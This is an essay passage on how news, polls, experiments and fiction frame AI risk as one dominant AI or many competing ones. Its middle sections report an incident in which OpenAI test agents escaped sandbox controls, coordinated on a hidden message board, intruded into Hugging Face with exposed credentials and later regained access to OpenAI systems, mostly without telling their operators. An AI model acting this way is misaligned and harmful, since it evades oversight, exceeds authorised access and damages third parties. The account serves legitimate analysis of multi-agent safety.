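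The share of articles with language about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two coders read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the release and about two-thirds afterwards. Some of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the sample. Readers can't tell from these sentences whether the threat involves one AI or many.

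Experts and leaders became more prominent after the release, and earlier research suggests that this group was small. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. They also cite a study that found that one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles about AI over 11 years. The scenarios that a few people find convincing could therefore dominate the news even if most researchers disagree. Neither study shows that this happened, since nobody recorded what the ten scholars thought about polarity.

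### Moltbook and the assistants behind it

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch, drew press attention early in 2026. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that was briefly called Moltbot. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (24 February 2026) covered OpenClaw as one of several developments in a rapid increase in the number of agents. Users typically run OpenClaw on their own computers, and it carries out tasks by calling on larger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Developers liked being able to test agents outside the rules of the big technology companies, but the lack of those rules alarmed security experts.

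In the same article, Axios described Gas Town, a collection of coding agents with names such as "Mayor" and "Deacons" that check one another's work, and compared it to a labour camp for bots. A story about the growing number of agents can include both Gas Town and Moltbook, but a developer who runs Gas Town controls every agent in it, even if there are dozens. On Moltbook, agents with different owners interact and no one controls them all, which is close to what Reid and colleagues call an open environment.

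Of the year's two big stories, Moltbook is closer to a multipolar scenario, but only on a small scale. Its agents held no significant power, and their owners could switch them off. Counting the agents also overstates their variety. A thousand owners might each control an assistant, but if all the assistants use the same model, a fault in that model could appear in every one at once. A post might also reflect the owner's instructions more than anything the agent would have written unprompted, so an argument between agents is weak evidence that they have independent goals.

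### What happened at Hugging Face

The fullest account of the intrusion is the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. In July the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to obtain the answers, and some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service meant for downloading software. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

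On 8 July some of the agents got around the controls and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details that other people had accidentally exposed, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to get into parts of its internal network and copy private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

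OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The agent that created the board later handed over to a successor with more computing time, and the successor assigned jobs to other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

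OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. The outside investigators looked at a narrow part of the episode over six days. They relied on AI agents to search the records, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently gave wrong answers.

### One company's copies or many independent actors

The attack involved hundreds of agents, but they all ran on two models from one developer, OpenAI. Most of the activity came from copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran with fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers.

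| | Moltbook | Intrusion at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Many | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack |
| Underlying models | Several, from rival companies | Two, with one doing most of the work |
| Who ran the agents | Many separate owners | OpenAI |
| Goals | Whatever each owner asked for | One test task per agent, later partly a shared effort |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. At the start, each agent was trying to pass its own test. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the agents had symmetric rather than identical preferences, but one agent's success did not prevent another's, so they lost little by sharing information. The agents that sacrificed their own runs behaved more like parts of a single project. The group also had disputes. When one agent proposed emailing a real person, another vetoed it, and the first complied.

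Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion. It clearly supports multi-agent safety research, since testing one agent alone would have missed the message board. As evidence about polarity, it is closer to the Agent-4 collective in *AI 2027* than to a world of rival AI powers. That comparison is also limited, because the fictional Agent-4 plans to protect its own goals for years, while OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test.

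On 19 July, agents running another internal OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access to part of OpenAI's own systems. This second model belonged to the same family as the company's next product but had different later training. The group blog Lawyers, Guns & Money wrote that much popular reporting left out several points, including a takeover by another class of models after the attack. The episode may be one of the more revealing parts of the story for anyone interested in how separate AI systems affect one another, because one group of agents made the next more capable without any agreement between them.

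### How "swarm" entered the story

The word "swarm" was in use well before the intrusion. OpenAI had used the name Swarm for experimental code for building simple agents, which one of its researchers compared to a cookbook in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Swarms*. Researchers had also used the word to describe a form of propaganda. *AI*, an August 2026 newsletter post by baronca, recalls an earlier paper about coordinated agents that enter online communities and make it look as if many people agree. Such a swarm is useful to a propagandist only because its agents look like independent people when one actor controls them all.

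In its first announcement, Hugging Face used the word "swarm" for actions and machines rather than for a group of agents, and it blamed a single system. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to "a swarm of tens of thousands of automated actions". The same announcement, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), attributes the campaign to "an autonomous agent framework" working across a swarm of temporary computing environments.

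After OpenAI's admission, at least one account narrowed the culprit to a single agent. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, an article for a security company's blog, begins with one agent that broke out of its boundary. Read alone, it is close to the classic story of one AI escaping from a laboratory.

News coverage changed after the investigations published in late August. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* described the agents as organising into a "swarm" that did whatever it took to achieve "its goal", turning several agents into a single actor within one sentence. Axios used "swarm" throughout but also described a sprawling hierarchy with a boss and management rules. It then imagined a swarm attacking banks, hospitals and power companies that humans might be unable to stop. By 23 September, CBS News had published an explainer, *What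 is an "AI swarm"* (2026), which put the risk of collaborating agents at the centre of warnings about AI's danger to humanity and compared the agents to hordes of extras from *The Matrix*.

Other writers chose words that made different parties responsible:

- **The company.** Schneier on Security's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) names OpenAI as the attacker in its title. Hugging Face's chief executive, quoted in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, remarked that people who think of cyberattacks think of states and hacker groups, not "a company like OpenAI".
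- **The agents as separate parties.** SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* comes closest to the research vocabulary. Only parties that are supposed to act separately can collude.
- **The agents as a group.** OpenAI called them an "agent collective" and described the incident as the first known case of such a collective attacking without authorisation. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, "collective" was also the agents' own word.

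The choice affects what response readers expect. If a company attacked another company, the obvious remedies are liability and better supervision. A guest in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* took this view, arguing that the weakness of OpenAI's monitoring deserved as much notice as the power of its agents. OpenAI's account gives that argument some support, since its staff had traced suspicious activity to the message board in late June and advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The word "swarm" instead draws attention to the agents and leaves out who was running them.

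### Morris's "tribe"

Michael Morris (2026) rejected the word "swarm" for another reason, arguing in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, a commentary in Fortune on 2 October, that the agents had behaved as a tribe. In his account, a swarm has no leader or shared script, and its pattern emerges as each ant or bird reacts to its neighbours. Members of a tribe, by contrast, learn norms, ideals and institutions from one another and pass them on.

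The details he lists fit that distinction. The agents agreed on commands such as HOLD and VETO. They introduced identity badges after impersonators began posting false messages, and some accepted losses for the group. A leaderless swarm would not have needed any of this. By Morris's definition, the Axios account of a swarm with a boss is contradictory, though most reporters probably used "swarm" loosely to mean many agents acting together.

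His explanation of where the behaviour came from is less convincing. Morris wrote that it emerged spontaneously, in the same steps as human culture but much faster. OpenAI traced it to training. The company had trained the research model to collaborate through an official tool, and agents had sometimes improvised other channels during training and earned rewards for doing so. The first notes of this kind date from May. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing on data an agent was not meant to share, rose sharply. The agents had therefore practised this behaviour before the July test. Human tribes also have long-standing ties and members who care what happens to them, and it is unclear whether anything similar applies to software that runs for a limited time on a test.

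The words "tribe" and "swarm" have different implications for polarity. "Tribe" suggests a power with its own interests that might bargain or fight with other tribes, so it makes the 1,200 agents seem like one new actor. "Swarm" suggests a force without a centre. Each word omits the fact that matters most for deciding what kind of scenario the incident resembles, which is that most of the agents were copies of one model on one company's computers.

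### Whether interest lasted

No monthly counts like those around ChatGPT's release have been published for Moltbook or the Hugging Face intrusion. Media Cloud, a searchable news archive, and GDELT could supply them, and Google Trends could show how often people searched for the two names, but no one seems to have published an analysis of either event using these tools. It is therefore unknown how much each event raised coverage of AI agents or how long any increase lasted.

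Publication dates give only a rough idea of how long interest lasted. Articles about the Hugging Face intrusion were still appearing on 2 October, eleven weeks after the first disclosure in mid-July. That is a long time for a computer security story, but new information kept coming out. OpenAI made its admission five days after the first disclosure, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference followed in August, and the two investigations came at the end of that month. Morris also wrote that reports of similar incidents had appeared every week since. A few prominent articles in September could reflect lasting interest among readers, or only a steady supply of new facts for reporters. Even this limited evidence is missing for Moltbook.

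The incident also had effects outside the news. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed its development of new models while it improved its safeguards, and more than 100 companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-powered cyberattacks. Attackers could use large groups of agents to carry out such attacks whether the world had one dominant AI company or many.

Slower, less visible scenarios got some coverage even without an incident to report. CBS News ran a story on gradual disempowerment, which one researcher called "a civilization-scale problem". It is listed alongside Raviv in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, whose author holds a fellowship funded by a nonprofit that supports AI journalism. When outside funders pay for some of the reporting, the number of articles is a less direct measure of what editors and readers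 wanted.

A proper count would have to follow a fixed list of outlets for several months before and after each event, and divide the number of relevant articles each week by the total number of AI articles. The choice of search terms could easily distort the result. A search for "swarm" would return articles about military drones and miss reports that referred to a collective, a tribe or a single rogue agent. Someone would then have to read the articles and record who controlled the agents, which none of the existing studies has tried.

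## Public opinion, experiments on framing, and fiction

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI many times in September 2026, soon after the investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion, and large majorities said they were worried. It is harder to tell what they were picturing, because people can use the word "AI" without saying how many systems they mean. Someone who fears that "AI" will destroy humanity may have in mind one machine, a million agents, or a company that owns them all.

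### What the poll questions presuppose

Some poll questions don't specify whether they mean one AI or several. YouGov (2026) asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)", and a Politico poll covered in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) asked about "advanced AI". Other questions use a plural, such as "AI systems" in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) or "AI models" in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* The questions in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) focus on companies, as does a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, described in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

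| Poll, 2026 | Key wording | Number of AIs | Who is in control | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring | AI will "cause the end of the human race" | Not stated | Not stated | 45% concerned |
| Politico, in Landymore | "advanced AI could destroy humanity" | Not stated | Not stated | About two-thirds see at least a "moderate" chance |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "future AI systems" could threaten human survival | Several | Not stated | 73% concerned |
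| CBS News | AI models will "act on their own" to harm people | Several | Nobody, when the harm happens | Most worry |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Companies building "superintelligent AI" | Not stated | Companies, at least at first | 58% opposed |
| Reuters | AI companies have not gone "far enough" to prevent serious harm | Not stated | Companies | 73% agree |

YouGov published its questions in full. The other wordings come from summaries, which may differ a little from what respondents saw.

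The "future AI systems" could all belong to one company, so the plural does not imply a multipolar scenario. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61% of respondents also expected people to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. That answer is consistent with both a single escaped machine and Critch's production web.

Small changes in wording may affect answers more than the number of AIs does. Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% are 28 points apart, though both concern human survival. Part of the gap comes from undecided people, who made up 18% of YouGov's sample and about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Without them, the figures are about 74% and 54%. The remaining 20 points could come from the use of the plural, from the difference between "could potentially threaten" and "will cause", or from events in the six months between the polls, and nobody can separate these causes afterwards.

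The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a British survey report, criticizes research on attitudes because it "typically treats AI as a single entity". The criticism is that such research groups very different uses of AI together, which is a separate problem from picturing one dominant machine. Both problems make it hard to know what people are referring to when they answer questions about "AI".

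### Questions that allow a comparison

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is an older survey but the most useful one for comparing scenarios. It covers 2,000 American adults, questioned in September and October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled professionals, and learned that "multiple companies" were trying to build it. They then rated possible reasons not to develop it.

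Three of those reasons come close to the scenarios compared here. The share of respondents who considered each a good reason was 64% for AI systems pursuing their own goals in harmful ways, 63% for a massive concentration of wealth and power, and 63% for AI systems coordinating with one another and excluding humans. These differences are within the 2.2-point margin of error. When asked, people who had never chosen to think about groups of AIs were about as troubled by them as by the more familiar dangers.

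Respondents who knew little about what AI can do judged the reasons less evenly, with 56% counting harmful goals as a good reason and 50% counting coordination among AIs. This group had only about 300 people, so the gap is only weak evidence that the danger of coordination is harder to grasp without background knowledge. Among the best-informed respondents, 72% counted each of the three reasons as good.

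The survey used a different list for "superhuman AI", and none of its six reasons requires more than one AI. They include extinction (66%), systems that become impossible to control (66%) and power concentrated in whoever creates the technology (65%). The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the results, argues for strict limits on such systems, and emphasises extinction, enfeeblement and concentrated power as the leading reasons. But all six reasons scored between 61% and 66%, so their order means little.

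YouGov's polls suggest that fear of extinction and fear of concentrated power can change separately. In its 2026 poll, 74% were concerned about the concentration of power in technology companies and 45% about the end of the human race. According to the Future of Life Institute, the figures a year earlier were 74% and 37%, so only concern about extinction had grown. Even the question about power is only loosely about a single-actor scenario, since power could be concentrated in several companies.

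In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The question did not distinguish single-actor from multipolar scenarios, since either people or AI agents could act alone or in large numbers.

Polls mostly present rivalry between states as a reason to build AI. In the 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette, 60% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73% put developing AI safely ahead of keeping a lead over other countries, and 23% put the lead first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October 2026 that slightly under half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with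 China, while about eight in ten thought the same of keeping AI under human control. None of these questions gave respondents who fear the race itself, as Critch does, an obvious way to say so.

People who answer in their own words may not mention any of these scenarios. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and the main reason they gave was that it produces inaccurate information. Concern about takeover or extinction may be sincere when a pollster raises it, even if most people rarely think about it otherwise.

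The nearest thing to a public vote on whole scenarios is the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which let website visitors choose among 12 futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. These range from a single AI that rules as a "benevolent dictator" to a "libertarian utopia" that people share with many superintelligences. Anyone could take part, including readers the book had already persuaded, so the votes cannot represent the public. The votes also reflect the futures people would like, which may be quite unlike the ones they expect.

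### Whether scenarios compete for concern

If people have a fixed amount of concern, every vivid story about one runaway AI leaves less for other dangers. Critics of existential-risk warnings have similarly claimed that the warnings distract from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

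Three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in all, tested how news headlines affect concern about AI. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it was already causing, or stressed its benefits. They then rated their concern about both catastrophic risks and current harms. Headlines were assigned at random, so any consistent difference between the groups should come from the headlines.

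The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry overall. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, described the findings as the first systematic evidence on the question. They fit an earlier philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported" because attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* proposes the more general rule that one worry about AI tends to accompany another.

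The experiments are strong evidence that individuals do not have a fixed stock of concern, at least in the minutes after reading a headline. A person can give every danger the top score on separate rating scales, but space on a newspaper's front page and money in a research budget are limited. A foundation that gives $10 million to research on deceptive models cannot give the same $10 million to research on markets of agents, however worried its staff are about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and leaves open whether dramatic warnings crowd out other subjects in funding and regulation.

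Single-actor and multipolar scenarios may also compete more directly than present and future harms do. Bias in hiring today and extinction in 2040 could both happen, but one AI's lasting dominance in 2040 would rule out a lasting balance among many AIs. A story that raises a reader's estimate of one outcome should therefore lower their estimate of the other. Their concern about the other outcome need not fall, since it might still seem dreadful.

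Worry does not necessarily lead to action, either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health raise more concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, which gives them a practical interest in which messages work, but also a reason to want an accurate answer.

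### A design that varies the number of AIs

Both sets of researchers changed the kind of harm people read about. To find out whether the number of AIs matters, researchers would have to keep the harm the same and change only who causes it. Four short news stories would be enough, each about AI that cuts off a region's electricity for a week:

| | One company in control | Several rival companies in control |
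|---|---|---|
| **One AI** | A company's only system causes the blackout | A system that the companies share causes it |
| **Many AIs** | A thousand copies run by one company cause it | Agents from each company cause it together |

Each participant would read one story, chosen at random. Comparing the rows would show the effect of the number of machines, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the number of controllers. Most real examples confound the two. Coverage of the OpenAI "swarm", for instance, described many agents and one company, so nobody could say which made it alarming.

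Participants would rate how worried the story made them and how likely they thought such an event was, and say what governments should do about it. They would also rate a danger absent from their story, such as a race between states, to test whether one scenario distracts people from another. At the end, the researchers would ask how many AIs were involved, to check whether participants had noticed. Asking again a week later could show which version people remember.

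The sample would not have to be enormous. Suppose that about half of readers are worried and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed on each side of a comparison:

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600.

Each row and each column combines two stories, so 800 readers per story, or 3,200 in total, would be enough. Testing whether many AIs are more frightening only when they have many owners would take about four times as many people, or 12,800, for an effect of the same size. That is somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

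### One machine or many in fiction

People could have formed ideas about AI from fiction before they answered any survey. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with a Cambridge research centre, draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts. Its main finding about fiction is that intelligent machines usually have human bodies, partly because film and television need actors. It also finds that stories tend towards extreme hopes or fears.

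A body suggests an individual, but the report's own examples include many groups. Sorting some of them by the number of machines and the number of independent powers gives two quite different pictures:

| Work | Machines | Powers among the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* | A workforce of robots | One, while they rebel together |
| E.M. Forster, *The Machine Stops* | One system spread across the world | One |
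| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress* | One computer with several personalities | One |
| The *Terminator* films | Many killing machines | One, the AI that directs most of them |
| Iain M. Banks, the Culture novels | Many benevolent Minds | Many minds, largely governing together |

*R.U.R.* and *Terminator* have many machines but a single centre of power, so a researcher could class them either with stories of many AIs or with *The Machine Stops*. Some stories change category partway through. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American and a Soviet defence computer discover each other, join forces and rule as one, much like the two AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

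Experts chose these examples as illustrations, so they cannot show what proportion of stories have one machine. The Royal Society report also describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI. Subtitles would be a poor way to count machines, because robots that do not speak have no dialogue. As with news stories, someone would have to go through a fixed list of films and record who controls the machines.

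The report covers mainly the English-speaking West. According to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon. This changes the mood of the stories but does not make them more multipolar.

### What people recognise, fear and expect

A story can be famous without frightening people, and frightening without seeming likely. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, measured the three separately in a British survey published in 2019. Of 1,078 respondents, 85% had heard of AI, and those people went on to consider eight short statements about its future. Here are five of them:

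| AI might... | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military power | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Suit us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |

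The last of the five statements was the least familiar, yet it worried as many people as any other. By contrast, more people expected the military power scenario than had heard of it. A poll only about concern would rank the last statement near the top and military power well below it, while a poll about likelihood would reverse them.

The statement about powerful computers comes closest to describing a takeover. Fewer than half of respondents had heard it, and under a third thought it likely. The plural "computers" again leaves open whether they act as one. The statement about military power refers to "our" strength, which implies that other countries have weapons of their own. More people expected this outcome, the more multipolar of the two, but that statement describes ordinary rivalry between countries with better weapons, not a contest among AIs. The answers predate ChatGPT and would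 probably be different now.

When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 answers mentioned robots. Only 14 people referred to fiction, and only two of those named *The Terminator*, although the Royal Society report calls it the image of choice for British news about AI safety. The question did not ask for films, so the answers are weak evidence of what respondents had seen, but they do show that the press's preferred image is a poor guide to how people explain AI.

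Almost 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. In explaining why, they blamed big business, distant experts and politicians who do not listen. One wrote, "Companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks." Respondents therefore had several powers in mind, most of them human.

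## Why some scenarios receive more attention than others

Most of the best-known stories about superintelligence end with one power in charge, and only 1.9% of the safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences concern interactions between AI systems. Seven causes could contribute to this pattern. Some would draw writers and readers to stories about one dominant AI, while others would lead researchers to study one model at a time, whatever future they expect.

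### One agent with one goal

A disaster that grows out of competition among thousands of companies lacks the central actor, plan and culprit of a takeover by one AI, so people may find it harder to picture and harder to blame on anyone.

Resnick's *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with about a dozen high-school students, who programmed simple creatures on a screen and watched what patterns they formed. Two students simulated a one-lane road on which each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up. A police radar trap caused a jam, as they expected. When they removed the trap, jams still formed, which surprised them and every other student who saw the program. Most had assumed that a jam needs an accident or some other outside cause. Scientists can make similar assumptions. In 1970 two researchers showed how slime-mould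 cells could gather into clusters without a leader, but for about a decade others still assumed that special "pacemaker" cells must start the process.

This habit is different from a preference for a single agent. *Agent tracking*, a paper on how people recognise living things, recounts a classic study in which 34 people watched a silent film of two triangles and a circle moving around. All but one described the shapes as living beings. The film had three characters, so people evidently have no trouble with several agents in one story. They find it harder to accept a process that nobody directs. A war between two superintelligences should therefore hold a reader's attention as well as a takeover by one, while accounts like Critch's production web should receive less.

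In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch explained the same extinction scenario in two ways. In one explanation, many agents each played a significant part and none was chiefly responsible, while in the other, competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. He considered both correct, but urged readers to look for causes beyond the usual "cast" of agents in stories about the future.

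Detail can also make a story more convincing than it should be. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the lesson to futurists who attach many details to their predictions.

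That error would make any detailed story seem more likely, including *AI 2027*, which has several AIs. Tversky and Kahneman described another error that is more relevant here. People tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome that requires a chain of likely steps, compared with one that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a takeover by one AI requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The probability that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now suppose competition among many AIs could end in disaster in twelve independent ways, each with a 5% chance. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Many people would probably still judge the takeover more likely, because each step sounds likely.

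Experiments on blame give more mixed support. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about a user who asks an AI to make money and an AI that does so by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, when the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but not for the AI, so participants still saw an AI that chose its own methods as a prominent cause. However, participants rated each party separately, so they could hold several responsible at once. Also, none of the stories involved a market or a conflict with many AIs.

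*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews other experiments with conflicting results about whom people blame. In one, people found more wrong with an AI that had violated a moral rule, but not with the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, they blamed a human, a group and a robot to a similar degree.

People may blame individuals less for harm caused by a group. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) found that people recommended less punishment for someone who caused a death with others than for someone who caused one alone. The difference appeared for deliberate and accidental deaths but not for failed attempts, which suggests that people saw each group member as less of a cause rather than as less malicious. If people judge AIs in the same way, a disaster to which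 many AIs each contribute a little may leave readers with nobody to be angry at. However, the culprits in these experiments were human, and the groups were small.

Some evidence counts against story structure as a major cause. When Bryson Gillette's pollsters asked Americans directly, nearly the same number were worried about AI systems coordinating with one another as about AI with harmful goals of its own. Most of Resnick's students also began to think in terms of leaderless patterns over eight to ten sessions. The habit of looking for a leader should therefore be weak among economists and ecologists, who study such patterns. Hanson, who wrote much of the early multipolar literature, is an economist, but he is only one example. Comparing the scenarios that researchers in different disciplines write would be a better test.

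### Early influence

People may also discuss an idea more because others are already discussing it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, called this process an availability cascade. It builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, so the danger seems more likely and people talk about it more.

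Kuran and Sunstein, an economist and a legal scholar, distinguished two reasons why beliefs spread. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people express the belief to win approval or avoid censure. The two can reinforce each other. In an example based on Love Canal, an American neighbourhood with buried chemical waste, two residents say the area is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees, so as not to seem stupid or callous. A fourth hears all three, does not know that one is pretending, and becomes sincerely alarmed.

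Joining an informational cascade can be rational. Suppose researchers choose between two scenarios one after another, seeing the earlier choices, and each has a private hint that is right two times out of three. If the first two choose the same scenario, the third does best to choose it too, even if her own hint points to the other. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the later choices add no information. The first two hints will both be wrong one time in nine, and the field could then settle on the wrong scenario even though nobody reasoned badly.

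The same facts can therefore support different beliefs in different places. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of nuclear power, which was widely accepted in France but feared in the United States. A cascade can also stay within one small group, such as activists who share a political aim. Kuran and Sunstein did not think cascades were always harmful, since a campaign can draw attention to a real problem that people have ignored for years.

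The author of the 2017 EA Forum essay *Utopia in the Fog* thought that interest in controlling a single superintelligence resembled an availability cascade, and could name only three individual researchers who had studied futures with many powerful agents. As a sign of the imbalance in popular culture, the essay noted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 319 Amazon reviews and Hanson's *The Age of Em* had 30. The author attributed the difference to multi-agent outcomes being "varied and complex" while superintelligence is "highly available and catchy", and did not expect the disparity to change.

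The book reviews are poor evidence for a cascade. *Superintelligence* had been on sale about two years longer and includes a chapter on multipolar scenarios, while *The Age of Em* assumes that advanced AI will arrive through brain emulation, which the essay itself calls a minority view. The essay shows that attention was unequal, but it doesn't trace how anyone came to hold a belief. Its forecast also looks wrong now, since multi-agent safety has its own foundation, research agendas and funding calls.

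Kuran and Sunstein's account suggests better tests. If early texts have a strong influence, communities that start from different texts should settle on different scenarios. Among Japanese alignment researchers, a 2017 interview started a discussion of an "ecosystem" of AIs and people that is much less prominent elsewhere. This fits the prediction, but differences in culture or training could explain it just as well. Reputational pressure should create a gap between what researchers say anonymously and what they publish. Multi-agent topics did well in O'Brien's anonymous survey, although few researchers publish on them. However, a shortage of suitable tests or jobs would produce the same gap.

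There is also reason to doubt that reputational pressure was strong. Kuran and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which many people agreed with a unanimous but obviously wrong judgement about the length of a line. They agreed much less often when even one other person dissented. AI safety has had prominent dissenters since Hanson in 2008, and Christiano's post about a different kind of failure was among the better-received posts on LessWrong. Researchers may have copied one another's scenarios, but fear of disapproval probably did not keep multipolar ones out of the discussion.

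### What companies gain from research

When Delaney and colleagues counted no multi-agent safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, they also considered what a company would gain from each kind of safety research. They looked at three incentives:

- **Reputation.** A company with a good record on safety attracts staff and customers, and avoids the damage of a public failure.
- **Regulation.** Some research helps a company to comply with laws, such as rules that automated decisions must be explainable.
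- **Usefulness.** Some research improves the product as well as making it safer.

Training models on human feedback shows how strong these incentives can be. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult users. It was the largest category in the count.

Usefulness also gives companies a reason to work on multi-agent safety, because customers will want agents that can deal with other agents. The other two incentives are weaker, since harm from several companies' systems is hard to attribute to any one of them. If the two cars that block the ambulance in Hammond's example came from different companies, each company could show that its car had behaved as intended. It would be hard for a newspaper to say which company was at fault, or for a legislator to say which should have run what test.

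Shared responsibility could discourage research. Suppose a failure would cost the companies involved $90 million and $40 million of research would prevent it. A company that expected to bear the whole loss would pay for the research. If three companies expected to share the loss equally, each would save only $30 million by spending $40 million, so none would fund the research alone, even though together they would gain $50 million.

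The companies could share the cost, but Delaney and colleagues note that joint tests might raise antitrust concerns, take a lot of coordination, and require researchers to discuss trade secrets with competitors. All of these obstacles could be overcome. Competitors already cooperate legally on technical standards, and the leading AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum partly to make cooperation on safety easier.

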